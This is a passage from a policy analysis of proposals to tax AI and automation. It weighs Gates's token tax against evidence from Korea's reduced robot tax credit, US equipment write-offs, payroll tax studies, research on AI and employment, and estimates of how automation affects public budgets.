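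The assumption that workers spend half their income on one industry's products is also hard to defend. For a real industry such as airlines, the share is a few per cent and the corrective tax is small. For the economy as a whole, the share is much higher, but nearly all the profits and AI payments then return as somebody's spending or investment. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one industry understates the problem because layoffs elsewhere also reduce its sales. This is true, but profits made elsewhere increase its sales. The remaining effect is the difference between how much workers and owners spend, which is real but smaller than *l*.

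A central bank would normally respond to weak spending across the economy by cutting interest rates, so that people borrow and buy more. The model covers a single period and has no central bank, so it leaves this out. Rate cuts have limits, though, and the US Federal Reserve had little room to go lower when it kept its main rate near zero for seven years after 2008. Rate cuts would also encourage automation by reducing how much a machine must earn to be worth buying. If investors wanted a 3% return instead of 4%, the $100,000 machine described earlier would have to earn $18,000 a year instead of $19,000.

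The trap is therefore most plausible when AI displaces many people quickly and interest rates are already low. Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a weakness in the economy, not a current crisis. Anil Gupta, a professor at the University of Maryland's business school, goes further in the school's *Smith’s Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates’ AI Job‑Loss Warnings* (2026), arguing that data on hiring and entry-level jobs show no disruption. His claim is hard to reconcile with the Stanford estimate that AI has cut employment among young people in the most exposed occupations by about 19%.

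### The value of work beyond pay

Gates accepts that his tax is inefficient in the economists' sense. In the passage of his 2026 essay quoted in Going Concern's *Bill Gates Proposes a Tokens and Robots Tax*, he says that critics overlook "the broader value of work for individuals and society" and that faster innovation will make a little inefficiency tolerable.

The value of work to individuals is already partly reflected in wages, because people accept lower pay for a job they enjoy. A worker who would hate to lose the job could offer to do it for less than the machine costs, though few workplaces allow this. The value to everyone else is a stronger argument, since neither the firm nor the worker takes it into account. When someone is out of work for years, their family and neighbourhood also suffer. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on these effects and think they would strengthen the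 case for raising employment, but leave them out because they are hard to quantify.

Larry Summers, whom they cite, called Gates's tax "protectionism against progress" in 2017, as Pringle reports. The two positions are consistent. If work is good for society, a government can pay employers to hire, which helps every jobless person, whereas a tax on machines helps only those whose work a machine could do at a similar cost. Katz thinks subsidies for workers at risk would be more practical than an automation tax, but subsidies cost money when budgets are already tight, while a tax raises it. Gupta would respond to growing displacement with a four-day week, which spreads the work among more people without a tax.

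In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the 10.15% tax reduces net output by 0.10% and raises employment by 1.14%. For an economy of about $31 trillion with 160 million jobs, that is at most $31 billion a year for 1.8 million jobs, or about $17,000 a job. Many people would consider that a fair price for keeping someone in work, but the trade becomes much less attractive when the machine is far cheaper than the worker. Keeping the $53,825 worker instead of the $30,000 robot costs somebody $23,825 a year, and more each year if the robot gets cheaper.

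### Sparing the useful machines

Gates wants to exempt AI that makes medicine and education cheaper. The models suggest exempting machines that save a lot and taxing those that save little. An exemption by field would often spare the wrong machine, because a hospital's check-in kiosk may save almost nothing, while a car factory's new robots may save a great deal.

A low tax on all machines makes roughly this distinction by itself, but it also raises the cost of the machines that firms keep using. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that their automation tax therefore differs from a robot tax, and that the best policy often subsidises machines in the tasks they do best.

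Katz doubts that officials could apply such a selective tax. The US tax code distinguishes buildings, equipment and software, but one program may help accountants while another replaces them. Driverless lorries could create new markets for fresh food and more local delivery jobs if they made long-distance transport much cheaper, though they might look like so-so automation because they save little and displace many drivers. He also cites French research in which automation increased employment in industries that face foreign competition, so a tax in those industries could destroy the jobs it was meant to protect.

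Zwick expects firms to relabel their machines to avoid an automation tax, and is more confident that the tax would create work for accountants than for other workers. After Congress introduced the immediate write-off, consultants began helping companies reclassify parts of new buildings as equipment so that those parts would qualify. These consultants now have their own professional society and code of ethics.

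Rajan proposes a simpler tax in *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, an opinion essay in Chicago Booth Review. The essay seems to have grown out of a newspaper column that Business Today's *AI Jobocalypse* (2026) reported in August. Like Gates, Rajan wants to tax tokens to offset the tax bias against workers. The rate would start low and rise with experience. He would combine the tax with a tax credit for training, which a firm could claim in three annual installments as long as the worker still had a job, even with another employer.

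In the layoff model, the tax and the training work well together. The tax makes firms automate less, and if the training helps displaced workers recover more of their pay, the tax can fall over time. Rajan's tax would not distinguish useful automation from so-so automation any better than Gates's would, but at a low rate the mistakes would do little harm.

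## What past tax changes did to jobs and investment

Rajan would start his tax low and raise it with experience. Governments already have some experience, because they have often changed the price of machines or workers by a few per cent, and economists have compared the firms that were more affected with those that were less affected. Nobody has studied a tax on machines that matches the tax on a wage, since no country appears to have levied one. Most of the studies also concern factory equipment, and many cover years before the first AI chatbots.

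### South Korea's smaller tax credit

The South Korean policy that many writers call the first robot tax was a change to a subsidy for automation. Korean firms that bought automated equipment could subtract part of its price from their corporate tax. This credit was due to expire at the end of 2017, and the government extended it for two years, at lower rates for larger firms. Without the extension, those firms would have received no credit. The "robot tax" label spread in August 2017, when *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, 2017) reported on the new government's tax plan.

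Kellogg Insight's *How a "Robot Tax" Could Reduce Income Inequality* refers to "tax penalties for companies that automate jobs", but City AM's *A robot tax is a tempting but misguided response* is closer to the law in calling the measure a limit on incentives. The statute, in the version from the Ministry of Economy and Finance (2017), refers only to facilities for improving productivity, which include robot controllers but also automatic warehouses, chip-making equipment and high-speed spinning machines.

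The rates for 2017 and 2018 come from Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, and those for 2020 from Deloitte's *Survey of Global Investment and Innovation Incentives* (2020).

| Size of firm | 2017 | 2018 and 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Large | 3% | 1% | 2% |

ITIF (2026) wrongly reports that the credit for large firms was cut from 7% to 3%, which would be twice the actual size of the cut. Medium-sized firms got their old rate back within two years. Korea merged its separate investment credits into one scheme in 2021, according to PwC's *Korea, Republic of*. An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2025) called for a 10% credit for all ordinary firms.

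The change was small. In Braun's example, a medium-sized firm that buys $100,000 of equipment gets $2,000 less from the credit. With ordinary deductions for wear included, the equipment's after-tax cost rises 2.6%, from about $75,500 to $77,500. By comparison, matching the tax on Gates's $50,000 worker would add 38% to the cost of the $30,000 robot.

### Korean robots and jobs after 2018

Braun and four co-authors compared robot installations in Korean industries with those in the same industries in Japan. Japan is also a heavy user of robots, though it has fewer than half as many per factory worker as Korea. From 2018 to 2021, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots a year than their Japanese counterparts. Within Korea, installations also fell more in industries where the cut affected more firms.

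The jobs analysis covers about 2,500 Korean firms. It pairs firms that lost part of the credit with similar firms that kept it, matched on assets, staff costs, investment, age and industry. It then splits the sample by firm size and age, which probably indicate how easily a firm could raise money. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

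| Firms | Change in yearly investment, as a share of total assets | Change in number of employees | Range for employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −2.8 points | +2.0% | −1.3% to +5.3% |
| Raise money easily | +0.3 points | +4.3% | 0% to +8.6% |
| Struggle to raise money | −5.5 points | +1.9% | −3.6% to +7.4% |

The average effect on employment is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An earlier abstract of *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) states that affected firms increased employment, but the full results support this only for firms that raise money easily. Total pay at those firms hardly changed, so the extra staff were probably low-paid.

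The employment study that Faivre and Cen cite is by DongIk Kang, Jung Hyuk Lee and Simon Quach (2024), who used tax returns to compare firms on either side of the revenue limits. Their main result, as Braun reports it, is that firms with revenues of 50 to 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million) employed about 3.8% more people after the cut, while earnings per worker fell. The increase in employment is close to Braun's 4.3%, although the two studies used different comparisons. Faivre and Cen take the Korean result as a sign that such a measure could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

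The direction of these findings is believable, but the fall in investment is too large for the smaller credit alone to explain. A 2.6% rise in cost would have had to cut robot purchases by 30%. Firms in the sample invested about 6% of their assets a year on average, and the affected firms' investment fell by nearly half that amount, yet only about a quarter of large firms claimed the credit. The new government also reduced other credits for large firms, including those for research and safety equipment, and raised some taxes, so firms may have responded to the whole programme. Korean robot installations had also started falling in 2017, even though firms that expected a smaller credit had a reason to buy early.

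The job figures have similar problems. Korea's minimum wage rose 16.4% in 2018, which probably hurt hiring most at the small firms used for comparison and would make the firms affected by the tax change look better. Deloitte describes a hiring credit that paid small firms more per new employee, which would have the opposite effect. Braun and her co-authors also excluded the most profitable companies, which probably buy many of the robots, from this part of the study because their corporate tax rate changed in the same year.

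Firms that raise money easily also increased their sales by about 6% and their operating profit by about 17%. Braun concludes that the old credit had paid for robots that were not worth buying, much like the so-so automation in the previous section. That is plausible because the country has the world's highest density of robots. But the firms' total investment did not change measurably, and there is no data on how many robots each one bought, so the link between fewer robots and higher profits remains a guess.

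### Faster write-offs in the United States

American evidence comes from the opposite kind of change, the faster write-offs for equipment that began in 2002. These are worth more to industries whose equipment lasts longer, because those industries would otherwise wait longer for the deduction. Economists can therefore compare industries that gained a lot with those that gained little.

Braun cites an estimate by Eric Zwick and James Mahon (2017) that letting firms immediately deduct an additional 20 percentage points of the price of eligible equipment increased investment in it by 10% to 17%. Firms that struggled to raise money responded 1.5 to 2.6 times as strongly as others.

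Employment also rose in two of the best-known studies. Daniel Garrett, Eric Ohrn and Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato (2020) compared US counties and found that employment grew more where local industries gained more from the write-off, but earnings per worker did not rise. E. Mark Curtis and colleagues (2021) followed manufacturing plants in confidential census data until 2011. Plants in the industries that gained most employed roughly 8% more people than other plants, and production workers were among those who benefited. Curtis and colleagues also found no gain in wages or productivity.

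Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang (2021) studied a separate write-off for smaller equipment purchases, which only some states copied into their own tax codes. Eligible firms bought more equipment and hired more skilled staff, but cut jobs made up of routine tasks. Total employment did not change significantly.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a cheaper machine can let a firm make the same output with fewer people but also lower its costs, which can bring in more orders. Suppose a new machine lets a factory make with 95 people what used to take 100. If lower costs bring in 8% more orders, the factory needs about 103 people, but with 3% more orders it needs only about 98. Curtis and colleagues studied manufacturing plants, which can often sell more if they cut their prices, and the write-off covered ordinary presses and conveyors as well as machines that replace people.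 Tuzel and Zhang separated routine jobs from the rest, so they could detect losses that don't show up in total employment.

A Finnish study that Braun mentions fits this explanation. Johannes Hirvonen and colleagues (2022) found that firms used a subsidy for new technology mostly to make new kinds of products, not to replace workers.

All these studies compare one group of firms or places with another. If a plant in Ohio wins orders from a plant in Indiana that benefited less from the write-off, the jobs gained in Ohio and the jobs lost in Indiana both widen the measured gap. The national gain in jobs is therefore probably smaller than 8%, and could be close to zero.

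### Higher and lower payroll taxes

Many supporters of a machine labour tax would accept a cut in payroll tax instead, so it matters whether payroll tax affects hiring. If workers bear the whole tax through lower wages, as Hemel suspects, a cut would raise pay and leave the number of jobs unchanged.

When Chile privatised its pensions in the early 1980s, payroll tax on firms fell by about 25 percentage points. Using data on manufacturing firms, Jonathan Gruber (1997) found that wages rose by about as much as the tax fell, with no effect on employment. High inflation probably helped, since it let employers adjust real pay quickly.

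Starting in 2007, Sweden cut the payroll tax that employers paid on young workers from 31% to about 15%. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim (2019) compared these workers with slightly older ones whose tax had not changed. The younger workers' take-home pay did not rise relative to the older group's, but their employment rate rose by two to three percentage points. An employer can hardly pay a 25-year-old more than a 27-year-old for the same work just because the tax differs, so the firm kept the saving.

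In the United States, Audrey Guo (2024) studied increases in unemployment insurance taxes, which vary by employer and state. Firms with large increases hired fewer people, especially young and low-paid workers, but hardly cut pay. In Colombia, Adriana and Maurice Kugler (2009) estimated that a 10% rise in payroll taxes lowered both wages, by about 1.4% to 2.3%, and formal employment, by 4% to 5%.

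The Chilean result is arguably the closest guide to the long-run effect of a tax that applies to every employer. The other three suggest that employers respond by hiring when a change is aimed at one group of workers or firms.

The evidence that payroll tax makes firms buy machines is much weaker. After the tax cut in Sweden, firms with many young workers had more money, expanded and increased their capital, so cheaper labour led to more machines. The best evidence that firms replace workers who become more expensive comes from minimum wages. Grace Lordan and David Neumark (2018) found that when US states raised the minimum wage, low-skilled workers held a smaller share of the jobs that machines could do. Employers can pass on a payroll tax by paying workers less, but not when those workers already earn the minimum wage. The payroll tax may therefore push firms towards machines mostly at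 the bottom of the pay scale, where Hemel calculates that federal tax on a parent's wage can be negative.

### The history of industrial robots

Research on robots and jobs mostly covers the years from 1990 to the mid-2010s, when car makers and electronics firms installed machines that weld, paint and assemble. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) found that between 1990 and 2007, US local labour markets whose industries adopted more robots lost jobs and pay relative to others. For the country as a whole, they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

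Studies of other countries found smaller losses or none. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots displaced German factory workers between 1994 and 2014, but that new service jobs made up for the losses. In Japan, Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito found that falling robot prices raised employment, probably because Japanese manufacturers exported more. Japan has also subsidised robots through a tax credit. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) found in *Robots on Sale* that eligible firms installed more robots, whereas in Korea both the tax change and its effect went the other way.

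Firms that adopt robots usually grow, even in countries where robots reduce employment overall. In France, Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) found that employment at manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 grew about 11% more than at other firms. Their competitors lost more jobs than the adopters gained. When robot adopters gained 20 percentage points of an industry's employment, the industry lost about 3.2% of its jobs.

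The firm with the robots may be hiring while a rival that bought none dismisses workers. If a dismissal charge covered only layoffs due to automation, the rival would owe nothing. A tax on robots would at least fall on the firm that automated.

Waldenström describes a study of 14 European countries from 2006 to 2018 in which robots reduced pay and employment among the most affected groups but barely changed the inequality of household incomes. Other earners in the household and existing taxes and benefits made up for most of the loss. This supports Summers's view that transfers can substitute for a robot tax, at least when machines are adopted slowly and welfare states are generous.

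### AI and employment in 2025 and 2026

The clearest sign of lost jobs is the fall in employment among young Americans in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare exposed and less exposed occupations within the same firm, so that a bad year for the firm would affect both. In August 2025 they first estimated the relative decline for workers aged 22 to 25 at 13%. A year later their estimate was the 19% mentioned earlier. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held up much better.

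Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini (2025) found a similar pattern in data on about 285,000 US firms. From 2023 on, companies that adopted generative AI employed fewer junior staff than other companies, mainly because they were hiring fewer rather than dismissing more.

Tax law may account for part of the decline among programmers. From 2022 until Congress reversed the rule in 2025, US firms had to spread the deduction for software developers' pay over five years. The change made programmers more expensive for many companies around the time ChatGPT appeared. It cannot explain the decline in customer service.

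In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could handle long tasks alone, so the finding is weak evidence about the systems firms buy today.

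Korean studies disagree even about the same country.

| Study | Firms that adopted robots | Firms that adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jeong and Jo, in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages* | Fewer jobs, lower wages | More jobs, higher wages |
| Bank of Korea paper, in Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption* | About 2% lower employment | Some job creation |
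| Park and Shin (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity* | More jobs, at first only temporary ones | More jobs, at first only temporary ones |

The results for AI are similar, but growing firms are also more likely to try new technology, so comparing adopters with other firms would count that growth as an effect of AI. The losses may also fall on competitors, as the French study shows. Park and Shin also found that workers' share of income fell in the firms that adopted AI, so a government that relies on wage taxes could lose revenue even when employment grows.

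### Seamans's objection

Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, answered Gates in 2017. As Pringle reports, he wrote that on the data then available "a tax on robots would be bad policy". He argued that firms would buy fewer robots, which would slow economic growth, and that where robots complement workers, firms would also hire fewer people and raise wages more slowly.

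Companies bought more equipment when Japan and the United States used the tax system to make it cheaper, and less when Korea made it more expensive. The response was strongest among firms that struggle to raise money, so a tax on machines would probably affect small and young companies most unless the law exempted them.

The American write-offs support Seamans's claim about hiring. If cheaper equipment led manufacturing plants to employ about 8% more people, more expensive equipment could reduce employment. But employment in Korea did not fall after the credit shrank, and it may have risen. The American write-off applied to nearly all equipment, much of which workers need to do their jobs, while the Korean credit was mainly for automated machinery. A tax that covered only machines that replace people should therefore reduce hiring less than Seamans feared, though it would need the kind of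 definition that Katz thinks officials could not apply.

There is little evidence for his point about wages. The American studies found no gain in pay when equipment became cheaper, so it is not obvious that pay would fall if equipment became more expensive. His point about slower growth is harder to check, because the studies compare firms within a few years of a tax change, while growth depends on what people across the economy learn over decades.

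### What changes when firms buy AI as a service

Korea's cut to its robot tax credit raised the cost of robots while their price was stable, at about $22,000 each from 2017 to 2019. AI prices are not stable. If the cost of the same AI work falls 13-fold a year, the drop would offset a 3% tax in about four days, so the tax would delay a firm's decision to automate by less than a week. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the response to a small token tax from the response to a lower robot credit. A tax large enough to matter would be far larger than any tax change in these studies.

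A token tax might change firms' behavior faster than a tax on equipment. A firm that pays for AI by the token can cut its use the day the price goes up, while a firm that has installed a robot keeps running it even if the tax credit for buying another one changes. But a token tax could have less effect overall if the firm has already dismissed staff and cannot easily hire them back.

The growth in output that saved factory jobs may be weaker in offices. A carmaker with lower costs can sell more cars abroad, but the insurance company in the earlier example won't receive more claims if its letters cost less to write, so its claims department will have no extra work. Demand for software may be more like demand for cars, since companies might order many more programs if each one cost less.

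Economists also lack the data that made the earlier studies possible. Manufacturers report robot sales by country and industry, but AI companies do not publish how many tokens each industry buys. And a national token tax would apply to every customer on the same day, leaving no untaxed firms for comparison.

Chicago's cloud tax offers a better test. It rose from 11% to 15% in January 2026, which made AI subscriptions about 3.6% more expensive for customers who pay the full tax. Researchers could compare firms in the city with similar firms in the suburbs, but they would need the firms' AI bills as well as their payrolls. Because the tax depends on where a firm has its main office, they would also have to check whether any firms had moved their logins out of the city.

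## Lost revenue, the yield of a machine tax and the alternatives

A 3% token tax would hardly change how fast firms automate, so the case for it depends mostly on the revenue it would raise. Whether governments will need that revenue depends on how much they now collect from wages.

### How much revenue comes from work

The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, about 51% of it from individual income tax and 33% from payroll tax. Adding these two taxes gives the often-quoted figure of 85% for work's share of revenue, but people also pay income tax on dividends, business profits and pensions. Korinek and Lockwood attribute about a fifth of income tax to business and investment. Using shares from 2023, when income tax was 49% of revenue and payroll tax 36%, they put work's share at three-quarters. Wenger's two-thirds would follow if pensions and other retirement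 income accounted for roughly another sixth of income tax, which is plausible.

Two-thirds is probably the most useful estimate of the share of federal revenue that depends on wages, because it excludes taxes on pensions, which do not fall when a robot replaces a worker. That share is about $3.5 trillion a year. If the country's total pay fell by 1%, the federal government would lose roughly $35 billion a year.

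European governments tax wages more heavily than the United States does, but they also have large consumption taxes, so wages provide only about half of their tax revenue. In the 2023 data that Bastani and colleagues use, the effective tax rate in the EU is 37% on labour and 19.6% on capital. Multiplying these rates by labour's and capital's shares of income gives labour taxes of about 19% of value added and capital taxes of about 9%. The contrast with the United States is smaller when state and local taxes are included, because American states and cities rely heavily on sales and property taxes.

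### What automation does to a European budget

Bastani and colleagues use a task model to estimate how AI would affect the EU's public finances. In the model, private firms produce goods, and governments pay for services such as schools and hospitals. In the main scenario, machines take over an additional 5% of all private-sector tasks and 2.5% of public-service tasks, at first saving 20% of the cost of each task. Tax rates stay the same, and everyone who loses a task finds other work.

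The table shows what happens to €100 of output if public services expand as fast as people want them to. All amounts are in units of private goods. Measured this way, output grows slightly faster than the 12% the economists report in real terms.

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | €100.00 | €112.60 | 13% |
| Wages | €51.90 | €53.40 | 3% |
| Income from capital | €48.10 | €59.20 | 23% |
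| Taxes on wages, capital and consumption | €44.60 | €49.40 | 11% |
| Cost of public services | €18.30 | €20.70 | 13% |
| Left for pensions and everything else | €26.30 | €28.70 | 9% |

The government collects nearly €5 more, but its revenue grows more slowly than output because most of the new income goes to capital, which is taxed at about half the rate of labour. If pensions and other spending grow in step with output, they cost about €1 more than the government has left, and the deficit rises by 0.87% of output. Almost all of this increase comes from income shifting from labour to capital. The labour share falls by about 4.5 percentage points, and because labour's tax rate is 17.4 points higher than capital's, the government loses revenue worth 0.79% of output.

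If the government instead provides the same school places and hospital treatments as before, the deficit falls by 1.5% of output. Private consumption then rises by 17% while public services don't grow, which voters may not accept for long. Services could grow by 7.3% without increasing the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

Automating hospitals and schools faster makes their services cheaper, but it also moves more income from labour to capital. In most EU countries the second effect is slightly larger, so faster automation doesn't reduce the deficit. The deficit depends much more on the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital. In the main scenario, it rises by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the gap is about 7 points, and by 1.43 in Slovakia, where it is 29.

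The result also depends on pensioners sharing fully in the growth. Cash benefits cost EU governments 17.6% of value added. If benefits rose only with prices, their share of output would fall by about 2 percentage points, more than enough to cancel the increase in the deficit. Raising benefits in line with wages would also cancel the increase. However, the model assumes full employment. If displaced workers stayed out of work, governments would lose more tax and pay more benefits.

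The deficit depends even more on who owns the capital. If foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds and pay tax on it only in their own countries, the deficit rises by 2.9 points whether or not public services grow. This is a realistic worry for Europe, which buys much of its AI from American companies.

### Earlier automation and tax revenue

Past evidence gives only weak support to the fear that automation will shrink the tax base. *Automation and Taxation* (Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, 2022) studied robots, computers and tax revenue in 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. Up to 2007, robots reduced total tax revenue, as income from both labour and capital fell. Computers and communications equipment had no effect on the total, because employment fell while wages rose. After 2008, neither technology had a measurable effect on tax revenue. Taxes averaged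 36.4% of GDP in 1995 and about 37% in 2016.

The finding on total revenue is more reliable than the breakdown by type of tax. Hötte and colleagues put labour taxes at only 11.8% of GDP, a figure that seems to leave out income tax on wages. The later period also includes the financial crisis, although they tested for its influence. AI could still reduce revenue more than robots did if it takes over many occupations at once.

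### Whether growth makes up the loss

Growth helps the US budget mostly by making existing commitments smaller relative to the economy. One scenario in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes that AI raises productivity growth by half a percentage point a year for 30 years and that all incomes rise in proportion. GDP ends up 16% higher. Federal debt, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects to rise from 101% to 175% of GDP, ends up 39 percentage points below that projection.

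Only 2 of those 39 points come from higher revenue. About 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP, partly because Social Security pensions rise only with prices after retirement. The economists warn that this improvement may be partly illusory, since Congress has kept most other spending roughly stable as a share of GDP for decades. The European model also depends on whether governments spend the proceeds of growth.

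Their harshest scenario is more relevant to a machine labour tax. Productivity growth rises by a full point a year, 6% of workers lose their jobs for good, and all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital. Debt still falls by 49 points. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only about 15% of this income, because taxes on new investment are low and people can put off paying tax on capital gains. If it collected 25.9%, the average rate for the richest fifth of households, debt would fall by 94 points, to below today's level. The 15% is a rough estimate, but the effect on debt depends heavily on how governments tax capital.

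Other estimates also suggest that AI's wider effects could offset much of the gain. Economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut annual US deficits from about 6% of GDP to 2%. But AI might also help people live longer and so draw pensions for more years, shift income to capital, push people out of work, raise interest rates and start an arms race. Together these effects could cancel more than half of the benefit, which Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts at $2.2 trillion by 2036. According to Third Way, a Washington think tank, the Budget Lab at Yale estimates that AI could reduce deficits by 1.6% of GDP, or by 0.8% after allowing for disruption to jobs.

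### What a tax on AI sales would raise

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. A 3% tax would take about $510 million of that, or $2 billion over a year. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year by July. Google, Microsoft and others also sell AI, often as part of other products, so the last two rows of the table only illustrate how large the market could be.

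| Yearly AI sales | Tax at 3% | Share of payroll tax receipts | Number of $50,000 jobs with the same wage taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion, Anthropic at its third-quarter rate | $2 billion | 0.1% | 178,000 |
| $100 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic in July | $3 billion | 0.2% | 262,000 |
| $300 billion | $9 billion | 0.5% | 785,000 |
| $1 trillion | $30 billion | 1.7% | 2.6 million |

Payroll tax brought in about $1.75 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so $3 billion is about 15 hours of receipts. A 3% tax on AI sales would raise as much as payroll tax only if those sales reached $58 trillion a year, nearly twice the size of the American economy.

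The actual yield would be lower, partly because some of these sales are to customers abroad, whom a tax on American use would not reach. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the effects of tax bills for Congress, also normally reduces its estimate of an excise tax's yield by roughly a fifth to a quarter to allow for lost income and payroll tax.

A 3% tax on AI sales could, however, cover the revenue lost to AI layoffs so far. If none of the 208,000 people in Goldman's count of AI layoffs had found new work, and each had earned $50,000, the government would be losing about $2.4 billion a year, less than the $3 billion the tax would raise. Goldman's estimate of a net loss of 11,000 jobs a month would add about $1.5 billion to the annual loss every year. AI sales would have to grow by about $50 billion a year for the tax to cover that, and Anthropic's sales alone grew by more than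 that in the past year. The tax would fall far short if the total wage bill shrank by 5%, which would cost the government about $175 billion a year.

Lawmakers' spending promises also depend on how much the taxes raise. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies. The AI Horizon Fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. Kelly's office did not immediately say how much the taxes would raise. If a tax on AI use raised $3 billion a year, repaying the advance from that tax alone would take ten years and leave nothing for workers during that time. Advertising may provide more at first, since American internet advertising was worth about $259 billion in 2024, more than twice the combined sales of OpenAI and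 Anthropic.

Kelly would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's previous wage for 26 weeks. Someone who had earned $50,000 a year would receive about $720 a week instead of, say, $450. If two million people were drawing benefits at any given time and each received $270 more a week, the change would cost $28 billion a year. The AI tax would cover only about a tenth of that, so the plan depends heavily on the other two taxes.

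### Other taxes and the same three aims

Gates wants a tax that raises money, removes the bias against workers and slows their replacement. The yields in this table are rough federal figures based on current receipts, CBO estimates and the Joint Committee's estimate for the immediate write-off.

| Change | Money per year | Bias against workers | Pace of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut payroll tax by one point | Loses about $110 billion | Shrinks | Slows slightly |
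| End the immediate write-off | About $36 billion, most of it early | Shrinks slightly | Slows slightly |
| Raise corporate tax by one point and keep the write-off | About $14 billion | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Raise taxes on capital gains and inherited gains | Depends on the rates | Shrinks slightly | Hardly changes |
| Add a 5% consumption tax | About $340 billion | Grows, unless it replaces payroll tax | Hardly changes |
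| Tax exceptional profits | Uncertain and probably late | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Take public shares in AI companies | Uncertain, possibly large | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Tax AI sales at 3% | About $3 billion | Shrinks very slightly | Slows by days |

Cutting payroll tax is the most direct remedy for the bias, and in Acemoglu and colleagues' model it creates jobs at a much lower cost than tax cuts for machines. But the lost revenue has to be replaced. A $3 billion tax on AI would fund a payroll tax cut of less than 0.03 percentage points, worth about $14 a year on a $50,000 salary. Dynan and colleagues add that abolishing payroll tax would weaken the idea that people earn their pensions, which has helped protect Social Security from cuts.

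The immediate write-off cancels the corporate tax on a machine that only just breaks even, so the extra revenue from a higher tax rate comes from investments that earn more than investors require. Korinek and Lockwood note that a tax with a full write-off and no deduction for interest would, in theory, fall only on these higher returns. A government that mainly wants money could therefore keep the write-off, stop companies deducting interest and raise the rate. One that wants to slow automation would end the write-off instead. Raising the rate and ending the write-off together would bring in more money, but economists who worry about investment would object to ending the write-off.

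Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center prefer broader taxes on capital income to a special tax on AI. They suggest higher rates on corporate profits and capital gains, and an end to the rule that wipes out the tax on gains when an owner dies. These taxes would also reach people who get rich from AI without running an AI company, such as shareholders in a retailer that replaces its staff. Gordon and Patel warn that a narrow AI tax could create a "fiscal illusion" that Congress had dealt with the debt.

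Korinek and Lockwood recommend a consumption tax as the main replacement if wages shrink. A tax that adds 25% to all prices has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. Someone who earns $50,000 can buy only $40,000 worth of goods, and someone with $500,000 in savings only $400,000 worth. The tax therefore collects from people who live on capital without discouraging investment. Because poorer people spend a larger share of their income, they would combine the tax with equal payments to everyone.

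A consumption tax is less attractive as a way to reduce tax bias, since it is partly a tax on work. Replacing all payroll tax would take a rate of about 25%, higher than most European VAT rates, and workers would still lose a fifth of what their wages can buy. The bias would shrink only because retired people and owners of wealth would pay part of the tax. The Tax Foundation's Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, favours taxing consumption, along with reforms to unemployment insurance and to the tax treatment of worker training, arguing that these changes make sense whether or not AI transforms the economy.

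### Exceptional profits and public shares

A tax on exceptional profits is appealing because a company that earns far more than its investors required would have invested anyway. But it is hard to tell excess profits from lucky wins that make up for investors' losses elsewhere. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail and one becomes worth $12 billion, so the investors gain $2 billion overall. A 50% tax on the survivor's $11 billion gain takes $5.5 billion and leaves them with a loss of $3.5 billion. The government could fix this by refunding half of the losses on the other nine, but few would vote to send $4.5 billion to the backers of failed AI companies. Gordon and Patel also think that such a tax may not raise substantial revenue for years.

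Public ownership avoids some of this because shares gain and lose value along with the company. Senator Bernie Sanders's June bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would give the public half of each large AI company through a one-time 50% tax payable in shares. The fund would pay dividends to taxpayers and spend money on education, health care and housing. If the companies were worth $4 trillion in total and the fund paid out 4% of its half each year, it would have $80 billion to spend, or about $235 per resident. That is far more than a 3% tax on AI sales would raise today. But companies that make losses could not cover the payout from profits, so the fund would have to sell shares.

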